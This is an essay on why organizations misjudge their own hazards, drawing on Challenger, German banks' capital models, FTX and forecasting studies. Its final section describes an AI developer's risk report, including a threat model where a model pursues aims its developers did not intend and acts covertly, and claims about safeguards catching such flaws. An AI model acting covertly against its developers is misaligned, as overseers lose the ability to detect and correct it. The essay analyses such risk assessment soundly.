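Feynman partly avoided this problem by also examining parts of the shuttle that had worked. He looked at the main engines because they had performed perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and he found the same weaknesses there. But the engines never caused a loss in the shuttle's 135 missions, so they are also an example of loosened standards that did not end in disaster.

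The shuttle's flight software was handled differently. A separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as very serious, even though no one had been in danger. The group had found only about six such errors so far. Feynman saw no sign that the programmers were gradually fooling themselves, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. Departments in the same organization, with the same leaders and the same pressure to launch, therefore treated signs of danger very differently. How well insiders see their own hazards may depend more on whether someone has the job of proving them wrong than on their being insiders.

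### What nobody knew at the time

Twenty-five years after the Challenger accident, NASA used a detailed model of the shuttle and the record of 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had hardly fallen over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

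A newspaper report reproduced on collectSPACE, a forum for space enthusiasts, gives the study's figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a later paper on the same work, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. By any of these figures, the engineers who said 1 in 100 were also far too optimistic.

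Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett then tried to separate what NASA could have known from what it couldn't. They removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model and found that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such an analysis would have given about 1 in 50. The engineers estimated 1 in 100, and management estimated 1 in 100,000. Dangers that nobody yet understood could therefore explain much of the engineers' error but very little of management's. One early analysis had put the risk at 1 in 35, although another had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

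These figures depend on hindsight. An analyst who knows which parts failed may exaggerate how likely they were to fail, and Hamlin acknowledges that the risks are easy to point to after 30 years. The newspaper's figures imply an average loss of 2.6 shuttles in the first 25 flights, but NASA lost one. At those odds, NASA would lose one or none about a quarter of the time, so the figures could be right, but a lower risk would fit the record better.

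Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, point out that even studies made a dozen years after the first flight gave risks many times lower than retrospective estimates. They blame this largely on a focus on hardware, when most launch failures start with human mistakes. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had typed a zero instead of a one into its software. The software checks missed the error, and staff at the launch site noticed something unusual but did not follow it up properly.

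A safe record can also become out of date when the equipment changes. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. According to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, this unexpectedly caused more debris to hit the shuttle and raised the total risk by about 80%. Foam from the tank later destroyed Columbia. The flights before the change had used a somewhat different vehicle, so their record was a less reliable guide to the risk of later flights.

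The same paper compares other technologies. Early in the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz programs, the chance of losing a rocket was about ten times what known problems accounted for. For the American Atlas, it was three times. For the Delta rocket, there was almost no difference, because its designers had adapted an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed on five of its first ten launches.

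The first detailed study of nuclear reactor safety predicted one core melt in every 20,000 years of a reactor's operation. Reactors worldwide have had three in about 15,000 years of combined operation, four times the predicted rate. If the prediction were right, the chance of three or more would be only about 4%. However, the study was about American reactors, and only one of the three accidents, at Three Mile Island, happened in the United States.

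### Experiments on near misses

The damaged rings were near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that organizations fail to learn from such events because people count them as successes. In their first experiment, students, NASA staff, and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission had failed.

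A second experiment tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier course for a simulated mission. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. To explain this, Dillon and Tinsley distinguish between the risk people can calculate and the risk they feel. The near misses made the mission feel safer, even though the failure data were the same.

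Feeling safer after a near miss is not always a mistake. Suppose the staff of our chemical company think it equally likely that their plant has a gas leak in 2% of years or in 20% of years. They also think it equally likely that a leak would catch fire 10% of the time or 50% of the time. They should then put the chance of a fire this year at 11% × 30%, or 3.3%. Now gas leaks and does not catch fire. The absence of a fire is good news, and should lower the staff's estimate of how often leaks ignite from 30% to about 24%. But the leak itself is bad news, and should raise their estimate of the chance of another one next year from 11% to about 18%. Overall, the risk of a fire goes up to about 4.5%. Staff who only notice that nothing burned will think it has gone down. (If they had already known exactly how often gas leaks, the lack of a fire would be the only news, and they would be right to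 feel a little safer.)

A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). When they see it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect can reverse. A plant manager might therefore get different reactions by describing the same event as "the valve held" or as "one valve was all that stopped a fire".

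The experiments don't show that people judge their own organization's risks worse than external ones, because the effect isn't specific to those risks. Newswise, which distributes research news, describes studies by the same researchers on floods and hurricanes, in which professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after experiencing a near miss. But if near misses wrongly reassure people, they will reassure insiders most, because people see many more near misses in their own work than in anyone else's. The chemical staff hear about every leak at their own plant that came to nothing, while the rival has no reason to tell them about its leaks.

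The experiments also leave out much of what happens in a real organization. Participants only read about the near misses. They had not caused or investigated them, and their careers did not depend on the next launch. An engineer who has spent a month examining an eroded O-ring might be more frightened by the erosion than a student who has read a paragraph about it. Vaughan's history suggests that the engineer might instead get used to it.

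### Security executives

Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed executives in charge of information systems about how vulnerable their organizations were to security threats. The executives rated their own organization as less vulnerable than others. The difference was larger when they compared it with distant companies that they shared little information with, and it was related to how much control they felt they had over the threats.

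Rhee and colleagues interpret this as optimistic bias. But the survey has the same weakness as Weinstein's studies of students, since most companies can be safer than average if a few are very exposed. The effect of distance could also arise because, as Moore and Small pointed out, people know more about themselves than about others, and executives know least about the companies they rarely talk to. Some executives may also feel in control because their companies have better security.

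Records of later break-ins could help show how well the executives judged their risk. If companies whose executives felt safest suffered fewer break-ins, the executives' confidence would have partly reflected real differences in risk, whatever their average bias. If the executives' companies as a group suffered as many break-ins as the companies they were compared with, their optimism would be hard to justify.

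Executives and specialists also disagree about cyberattacks, although much less than NASA's managers and engineers did about the shuttle. Fortune (2017) reported on a survey for the defence company BAE Systems in which IT specialists put the average cost of a successful attack at $19.2 million, while top executives put it at $11.6 million. Fortune notes that the specialists may be more alarmist or may better understand the damage. We can't tell which without knowing the actual costs. NASA's engineers were closer to the truth than its managers, but that doesn't mean the more pessimistic group in an organization is always right.

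### Banks that set their own requirements

Loans are easier to study than rockets. Borrowers default every year, so there are enough outcomes to measure calibration, and researchers can examine the records without waiting for a disaster. A default is also a risk to the bank itself, because the bank loses money.

A bank has to fund part of each loan with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed, which made lending cheaper for the bank. These estimates are an example of self-assessment, an organization's formal estimate of the risk it poses or faces.

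Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' default estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012 at the 45 German banks that adopted their own models for setting capital. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time. Banks also reported estimates for loans whose models were awaiting approval, but those estimates did not yet affect their capital. The researchers could therefore compare estimates that saved a bank money with estimates by the same bank that didn't.

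| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that affected capital were too low in all five years, while the others were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that. If banks were generally optimistic about their own borrowers, that would have lowered both sets of estimates.

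Because the two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, Behn and colleagues compared estimates for firms that had borrowed from two or more of these banks. A firm's chance of default should be the same whichever bank estimates it. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not. If one bank put our chemical company's chance of default at 1%, a bank whose capital depended on the estimate would typically put it between 0.7% and 0.8%.

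Ignorance doesn't easily explain the bias either. The models whose estimates affected capital were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, as one might expect, since banks had to start with models backed by plenty of data. These banks' estimates had good discrimination but poor calibration, like those of the optimistic but well-informed manager, whose forecasts only needed lowering by 20 points.

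The interest rates are the best evidence that the banks knew about the risk. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more to make up for expected losses. If the banks had believed that the loans with low risk estimates were safer, competition should have pushed down the interest on them. Instead, the banks charged more for these loans, even when lending to the same firm in the same year. The supervisors did not see these interest rates. Behn and colleagues could work them out for only a small part of the loans, using repayments and company accounts, and interest can also differ for reasons other than risk. Still, it is hard to see why a bank would charge more for a loan it sincerely believed was safer.

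#### Other explanations for the low estimates

One innocent explanation for the banks' low risk estimates is that the most optimistic bank may offer a firm the best terms and win its business, so only that bank's estimate enters the records. But a bank that won business by underestimating the risk should have charged lower interest, not higher.

Another possible explanation is that the rules were too rigid. Supervisors expected banks to keep using the approved models, so the models' estimates might have lagged behind what loan officers knew, whereas banks could change interest rates freely. If so, giving banks more discretion should have helped. Some banks were allowed to estimate more of the quantities that determined their capital requirements, such as how much they would lose after a default. Their loans had lower requirements and higher losses than those of banks with less discretion,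 so discretion seems to have made the problem worse.

The size of the bias also depended on how much a bank stood to gain. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same firm, as did banks that relied more on lending for their income. Larger banks gave somewhat higher estimates, so size alone did not make the bias worse.

The banks underestimated defaults most for the loans they rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks expected 0.06% to default and 0.53% did. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only 1.2 times as common as expected. Honest errors would produce part of this pattern, because estimates that are too low by accident are more likely to be among the lowest. But honest errors would also make the highest estimates too high on average, and these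 were too low as well.

Banks could have produced these low estimates without anyone falsifying a number. When a group of existing loans moved to the new rules, the estimates for those loans did not suddenly drop. The problem was mainly in new loans. By 2010, loans made in the year after the rules took effect had defaulted more often than estimated, and the gap between actual and estimated default rates was about one percentage point larger than for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped entering unfavourable impressions of a borrower into their models, such as doubts about its managers. A loan officer could honestly have used those doubts to set the interest rate without passing them to the department that ran the model.

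If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed an estimated €34.7 billion more capital for the part of these loans that collateral did not cover, an increase of 76%.

### When banks were too cautious

Banks' forecasts of their trading losses at first had the opposite bias. Each day, large banks estimate a loss, called value at risk, that their trading should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. If losses exceed it much more often than that, the bank has been too optimistic, and if they almost never do, it has been too cautious.

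An early study, *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001), tested large US banks' forecasts of their own trading losses. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, summed up the answer as "very inaccurate", because the estimates were too conservative and the days when losses exceeded them tended to cluster. The estimates were too conservative partly for technical reasons, such as the inclusion of fees in trading revenue, which cushioned the losses. Manganelli added that supervisors punish a bank for underestimating its losses but not for overestimating them.

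O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that banks' estimates of their potential market losses were highly conservative before the 2008 financial crisis, but that losses exceeded the estimates too often during it, and on days close together. A long-run average can hide this change. Suppose a bank's losses should exceed its estimate on 1% of days, but do so on 2 of 1,000 calm days and 12 of 250 crisis days. The overall rate is 1.1%, close to the intended 1%, but the rate during the crisis is nearly 5%.

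Supervision may explain why banks were cautious about trading and optimistic about loans. *Strategic under-reporting of bank risk* describes how regulators count the times a bank's trading losses exceed its estimate and penalize it for too many in a year. A bad trading forecast can therefore show up the next day, whereas a one-year default estimate of 0.06% can be wrong for years before anyone is sure, especially when supervisors check each model separately. But banks have considerable discretion over their trading models, so the penalties do not remove the temptation to under-report risk. The studies also cover different countries and years, and no one has shown that the same banks changed their bias to suit the penalty.

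The early trading record is a good reason not to assume that organizations always understate their own risks. It also suggests that an organization's caution in quiet years may be a poor guide to how it will forecast in a crisis.

### Not seeing, not believing and not reporting

An organization's estimate of a hazard can be too low because nobody there knows about the danger, because the people in charge don't believe the people who know about it, or because they do believe them but state a lower figure anyway. The published number may be the same in all three cases, so investigators need other evidence to tell which one occurred.

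If no one in an organization has noticed a danger, private estimates of the risk should be low throughout, and the organization's files should contain little evidence of it. This roughly fits the part of the shuttle's risk that only the accidents revealed. More testing might have helped uncover that part, but more honesty would not have.

If managers don't believe the warnings they receive, their risk estimates should be lower than those of the people warning them. At NASA, managers put the shuttle's risk 1,000 times lower than engineers did. The two groups were therefore not equally ignorant, but the gap doesn't establish what the managers privately thought. Feynman could not decide whether they exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

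Showing misreporting requires two estimates from the same source, such as a bank's reported default probability and the one implied by the interest it charged. Our chemical company might tell the regulator that a serious accident has a 1% chance this year, but buy insurance at a price that only makes sense if it expects a 4% chance. The insurance purchase would then be better evidence of what the company believes than its report. Anyone judging an AI company's risk report could look for similar actions, such as how closely the company monitors its own models.

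Saying that "the company knew" about a risk can be misleading. At a bank, the loan officer may know that a borrower is in trouble while the person who signs the capital report does not. The bank then understates its risk even though nobody reported a figure they disbelieved. Punishing liars would do little in such a case, but requiring the two departments to explain why their figures differ might help more.

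The causes can also lead to one another over time. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper, early risk estimates for the Apollo moon program were so disturbing that the agency stopped making them to avoid public concern, and it then designed the shuttle without risk analysis too. If that account is right, people who did not want to report a danger left their successors without an estimate of it. Some of the managers who later testified to a risk of 1 in 100,000 may have been sincere.

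## Whether skill at world events carries over to one's own affairs

People who study global dangers might be better than NASA's managers at noticing danger in their own organization, since they think about unlikely disasters for a living. Tyler Cowen used the collapse of FTX to argue that they are not, and that we should therefore trust them less about more remote dangers too.

### FTX and the Future Fund

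FTX was an exchange where customers traded and stored cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and said he was making money to give it away. In 2022, FTX set up the Future Fund, which paid for work on existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, such as an engineered pandemic or AI that nobody can control.

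FTX had secretly passed billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, FTX couldn't pay them. According to *Timeline of FTX collapse*, it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and charities lost grants the fund had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

Cowen made his argument that month in *A simple point about existential risk*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund saw the danger to the fund itself, although they were "as close to it as one could possibly be". He was therefore sceptical that they could predict existential risks, which involve far more complex and distant systems. He would rather invest in talent and good institutions than in fine-tuning such predictions.

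In its strongest form, this argument is that the Future Fund's staff only had to ask how likely their funding was to continue, which didn't require detecting a fraud. The fund depended on one young company in a volatile industry, and a hack, a new law or a fall in crypto prices could also have ended its funding. The staff had good reason to care about this risk, and their work consisted of taking unlikely disasters seriously. If they didn't do so when the danger was close and fairly ordinary, it is fair to ask why they would do better on an unprecedented AI catastrophe.

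Cowen added that many of the real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty. If he is right, FTX was a relevant test, because someone who can't tell when an admired founder is taking reckless risks may also misjudge the people who run laboratories or governments.

### What Cowen's critics can answer

One reply is that professional investors missed the fraud at FTX too. They had invested about $2 billion in the company, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. Jeff Kaufman, whose own work FTX may have partly funded, accepts some of this defence in *If Professional Investors Missed This* (2022), but thinks it excuses effective altruists too easily. An investment firm can lose everything on half of its investments and still make money overall. Charities that relied on the Future Fund could not offset the loss that way, and the movement had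 also put its reputation behind Bankman-Fried.

The investors' failure shows that a routine check could easily miss the fraud, but not that someone with more to lose would have missed it. This evidence also leaves out investors who considered FTX and stayed away, because they left no record.

In *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* (Metaculus, 2021), 39 people on Metaculus, a website that collects public predictions, directly forecast whether this would happen by the end of 2022. Their combined forecast was 2% when the question closed that March. On a matching question about Coinbase, a rival exchange that survived, 72 people gave 3%. FTX did default, which doesn't necessarily make the 2% forecast wrong. But the forecasters seem to have known nothing that made FTX look riskier than Coinbase, though they may have made the two forecasts at different times.

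These forecasters were probably mostly outsiders, so their forecast is the nearest thing to a benchmark for the fund's staff. The staff don't seem to have published any forecasts, so we can't say whether they would have done better or worse than 2%.

Another reply is that spotting a fraud and estimating the risk of a pandemic require different knowledge. People would trust volcano scientists' eruption forecasts just as much after a crooked accountant stole the scientists' savings, but they would trust them less if the scientists had built their observatory in the path of the lava. The Future Fund's case lies between the two, because its staff were not accountants but did have to judge neglected dangers in many fields.

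The best defence of Cowen's inference is that judging many fields requires general habits, such as looking up base rates and considering unpleasant possibilities, which should help people assess a donor as well as a virus. But people may have these habits and not apply them to themselves. Epley and Dunning's students used base rates when they predicted their peers' behaviour but hardly at all when they predicted their own. If most people do the same, failing to predict one's own affairs is weak evidence about how well one forecasts anything else. Cowen's inference therefore works best if people judge their own affairs about as well as other people's.

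The third reply is that the failure was one of governance. In *How could we have avoided this*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that the main mistake was that very few people had treated misconduct at FTX as worth discussing, so few had put any probability on it, right or wrong. Others listed warning signs, including the departure of about half of Alameda's staff at one time. One participant had made a prediction market and investigated a little, but hadn't seen what to do with the resulting suspicions.

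This resembles Turner's account of how disasters build up, in which different people hold pieces of information that nobody puts together. Kaufman suggests this happened because effective altruism is a collection of separate organizations, and it was not clear whose job it was to check on FTX or whether somebody was already doing so quietly.

Some of the warnings may have reached people in charge. A comment on *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) quotes a Time magazine report in which former Alameda staff accused Bankman-Fried of misreporting numbers and treating different kinds of capital as "all one pool". According to the comment, the report doesn't specify exactly what the staff told the movement's leaders. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he had trusted Bankman-Fried.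 If leaders heard the accusations and discounted them, their failure was closer to that of NASA's managers than to ignorance.

All of this looks easier in hindsight than it was. Another participant in the forum discussion asked whether anyone could list all the dangers with a 1% chance of happening, let alone find competent people to investigate each one. Investigating only FTX would have required knowing in advance which danger would happen.

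The governance reply supports Cowen's recommendation of better institutions. If nobody at the fund had the job of questioning its donor, better forecasters would not have helped much, and better institutions might have. But the reply weakens his reason for doubting the fund's estimates of other risks, because people's failure to ask one question is little evidence of how well they answer the questions they do ask.

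### How much one failure should count

Suppose that before the collapse you thought there was a 50% chance that the Future Fund's staff were skilled at judging risks. Suppose also that skilled groups miss a fraud like this one 90% of the time and unskilled groups miss it 97% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, your belief in their skill after they missed it should be

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 0.48

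Your belief that the staff are skilled should fall by only two percentage points after they miss the fraud, because nearly everyone misses such frauds. If they had spotted it, your belief should have risen to 77%, since skilled groups would spot such a fraud 10% of the time and unskilled groups 3%.

These miss rates are invented. What matters is the ratio between them, and other assumptions make the failure much more damaging.

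| Skilled groups miss it | Unskilled groups miss it | Belief in skill falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 48% |
| 50% | 97% | 34% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |

Someone who accepts the strongest form of Cowen's argument would choose the second or third row. On that view, the staff only needed to notice that their money came from one risky company, not to uncover a crime, and a skilled group should manage that fairly often.

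But then we would need to know that they failed to notice the risk. A charity can reasonably accept money from a donor who has a 10% chance of going bankrupt each year, as long as it warns the people it funds. Someone who privately estimated that risk and took the job anyway would have made no forecasting error, but outsiders couldn't distinguish them from a colleague who had never thought about it.

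Repeated failures would also be stronger evidence than one. With the miss rates in the first row, missing ten separate frauds would lower a 50% belief to 32%, provided the misses were independent. If one trusted friend had vouched for all ten, the misses would be closer to a single failure.

The calculation so far also assumes that judging one's own funders and judging global risks are the same skill. Suppose instead that 60% of groups with good judgment about their own funders also judge global risks well, compared with 40% of groups without it. Then even proof that the staff had bad judgment about their funder would lower the probability that they judge global risks well only from 50% to 40%. Missing the fraud, with the miss rates in the first row, would lower it to 49.6%.

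So the argument depends on how strongly skill at predicting world events correlates with skill at predicting one's own affairs. We can't estimate that from one bankruptcy, but we might be able to from forecasters who answer both kinds of question.

### Firms that forecast their own sales and the economy

Bloom and colleagues studied the largest such group, more than 20,000 British firms. In 2017 and 2020, the firms forecast their own sales and the growth of the national economy. They also answered 12 questions about how they monitored performance, set targets and rewarded staff, and the researchers combined the answers into a management score.

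The firms were not optimistic about their sales, unlike the students and trial leaders who missed their deadlines. On average, the firms expected no growth over one year (0.0%), and sales grew by 0.4%. The survey's first round followed Britain's vote to leave the European Union and its second followed the first COVID-19 lockdown, so gloom about the economy may have offset some optimism.

The average error was close to zero, but the median firm missed its one-year sales growth by 5.8 percentage points and its two-year growth by 12.2. When Bloom and colleagues averaged each firm's errors over the two periods, the median was 8.9 points for sales and 7.2 points for GDP.

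The comparison doesn't show that firms judge themselves worse than they judge the economy, because one firm's sales usually vary much more than a whole country's output and so are harder to forecast. The firms seem to have known this, since they were less certain about their sales than about GDP. The two medians also summarize very different amounts of evidence. Thousands of firms had their own surprises in sales, but they all faced the same few surprises in GDP, including the pandemic. A different pair of years could easily reverse the order of the medians.

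Firms with higher management scores forecast both their own sales and GDP more accurately, which is the better evidence on whether skill carries over. Firms at the 90th percentile of management scores had average sales errors about 3.5 points smaller than firms at the 10th, a reduction of a fifth. For GDP, the difference was only 0.3 points, or about a twentieth. After the researchers allowed for characteristics such as size, age, ownership and managers' education, the GDP difference halved and the sales difference grew slightly.

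This suggests that some general competence helps with both, but it may not help much. Suppose management quality had a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy on sales and with accuracy on GDP, and nothing else linked the two kinds of accuracy. Their correlation with each other would then be only 0.04, so you could learn almost nothing about the accuracy of a firm's sales forecasts from how well it had forecast GDP.

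The study also doesn't show that good management causes good forecasts. Stable firms could find it easier both to set targets and to predict their sales. Bloom and colleagues partly ruled this out by controlling for how much each firm's sales had fluctuated over the previous five years, but they acknowledge that they can't separate cause from effect. Some firms may have made lucky forecasts and prospered because of them.

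Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* that a large firm may forecast its own sales well because it is good at forecasting or because its sales are steady. Comparing firms' GDP forecasts helps separate these explanations because every firm is forecasting the same figure. In the paper's 25 years of data on more than 1,000 large Japanese firms, those with more accurate GDP forecasts were more profitable the following year. Forecasts that were too high and forecasts that were too low were both associated with lower profits.

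The link between accurate GDP forecasts and higher profits was strongest in firms whose business depended most on the economy. If accurate forecasts were mainly a sign of good judgment that also helps people run their own affairs, they should go with higher profits even in firms that hardly depend on GDP. It seems more likely that much of the benefit came directly from the forecasts. For example, a steelmaker that correctly expects a recession avoids hiring people it won't need.

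Bloom and colleagues also report a result on firm survival, which is closer to a hazard. Firms with larger errors, on either sales or GDP, were less likely to be active in 2022. Each additional point of error on GDP was associated with a chance of survival about a quarter of a percentage point lower. But nobody asked the firms to forecast their own closure, so the result doesn't show whether they could have predicted it.

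### Funders' and individuals' records

Some effective altruism organizations keep scored records of their forecasts, and their forecasters resemble the Future Fund's staff much more than British sales managers do. The largest published review is from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of work on existential risk. Its staff can add predictions to the internal write-up of each grant and later mark them true or false.

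Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had marked 743 of them true or false. Their Brier score was 0.217, where lower is better. Always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25, and always predicting the base rate would have scored barely better, because about half of the events happened.

Prieto gives the resolution as 0.037, so poor calibration must have added only about 0.004 to the score. Among leaders of clinical trials, it added 0.064 to 0.406. The grant-makers were therefore nearly unbiased, but not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto notes that they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. The one large error was on forecasts above 90%. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were just eight of them. Prieto later grouped all the forecasts into those above and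 below 50% and found weak evidence of overconfidence.

These forecasters had an advantage over the trial leaders because they were mostly predicting what somebody else would achieve. They may also have unintentionally inflated their record, since the person who made a forecast usually scored it too and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt when the outcome was unclear. Staff had not yet scored 45% of the forecasts that were ready to be scored, and those may have turned out differently.

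Most of the forecasts Prieto lists as examples are about the organizations that receive grants, such as whether one would have staff in at least two more European countries. Some are about the world, such as whether researchers would deliberately infect volunteers to test a COVID-19 vaccine. A few are about Open Philanthropy itself, such as whether it would want to renew a grant (forecast at 80%). None of the examples is about a danger to Open Philanthropy. Separate scores for the three kinds would be good evidence on whether skill carries over, but Prieto reports only a combined score.

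*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (GiveWell, 2024) is a smaller review by GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health charities. It covers 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 that staff made between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff thought likely happened slightly less often than forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often. For example, events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time. The forecasts were therefore too extreme in both directions, rather than too hopeful.

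GiveWell found that it was too optimistic about timelines, both its own and those of the organizations it works with. In one case, staff gave a 60% chance that their estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. They didn't have enough new data to update the estimate by then, so they couldn't score the forecast. Delays like this can make an organization's record look better than it should, because they leave out forecasts that might have been misses.

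GiveWell's staff have also held a tournament with questions about elections, the Olympics, celebrity couples and GiveWell's own metrics. This is almost exactly the comparison we need, because the same people forecast both world events and their own organization's results. However, GiveWell hasn't published the scores in its review, and the questions about GiveWell covered performance measures rather than risks.

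No published tournament seems to have scored the same people on both world events and risks to their own employers. Google's internal prediction markets come closest, but they show how biased the workforce was on each topic, not whether the best forecasters of external news were also the best at forecasting Google's deadlines.

Individuals could provide some of the missing evidence. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, for example, has published yearly predictions about both politics and his own life, and scored them afterwards. Anyone who does this can compare the two sets, but may need several years of predictions. If you make 50 predictions a year about your own plans, each with 80% confidence, and only 70% of them come true, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about once in 15 years. One such year is therefore not very convincing, but five would be.

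### What the existential risk tournament showed

Cowen's argument works only if people who forecast existential risks had some reputation for skill to lose. The best test of this so far is a tournament run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, just before FTX collapsed. The 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts about world events. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, including some about outcomes as far off as the end of the century.

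*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. That is about the difference between the middle of a class and the bottom 3%.

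But individual participants did not beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the existing trend. The median of the participants' forecasts did better than individuals by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Such methods are hard to beat in ordinary years but useless for warning of a disaster. For example, someone who predicted each month that FTX would survive the next would have been right until it went bankrupt in November 2022.

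The participants' largest errors were on AI, which advanced faster than they expected. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
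| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had the better proven record on world events, yet they did worse than the experts on these four questions. Skill may not carry over fully even from one kind of world event to another, which makes it less surprising if it doesn't carry over to forecasts about one's own employer. But these shouldn't count as four separate failures, because one mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress could have caused them all.

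The participants also sometimes expected too much change. Both groups thought green technology would advance faster than it did. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The organizers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. They found no consistent relationship between the two, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried about the end of the century as the least accurate. This could mean that both optimists and pessimists can be good forecasters, or that 38 questions are too few to reveal a difference in skill between them. Either way, the results don't yet show whose long-term estimates are right.

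Older forecasts don't supply the missing evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of predictions made at least ten years ahead. He found that many were too vague to score, and even for precise ones it could be hard to find out what had happened.

Cowen was therefore right to be cautious about estimates of existential risk, but the tournament is a better reason for caution than FTX is. It covered 38 outcomes on the relevant subjects, whereas FTX was a single outcome. The participants knew more than the public but had not shown that they could forecast better than a straight-line extrapolation. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030.

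## AI companies' risk reports and what outside reviewers found

Some AI companies now publish formal estimates of the harm their own models could do. These are self-assessments, like the German banks' default estimates, but they concern catastrophes that have never happened, so nobody can check them against a loss rate. The next best thing is to compare them with the judgment of outsiders who saw some of the same evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let METR do this several times. (METR is the non-profit that ran the trial with software developers.)

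### How a risk report reaches its conclusion

Anthropic's August 2026 report starts from threat models, descriptions of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. One is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend while doing work where it could cause great damage. Another is automated research, in which AI speeds up science, including AI development, to a dangerous degree. The report also covers chemical and biological weapons.

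In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes a series of claims about each threat model, gives evidence for them and arrives at an overall rating. The misalignment section has eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that they are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody has found, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the flaws they might have. Anthropic also claims to have considered the ways in which things could go wrong. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, which is hard to check. At NASA, dangers that nobody yet understood made the shuttle about five times as risky as a detailed analysis would have shown.

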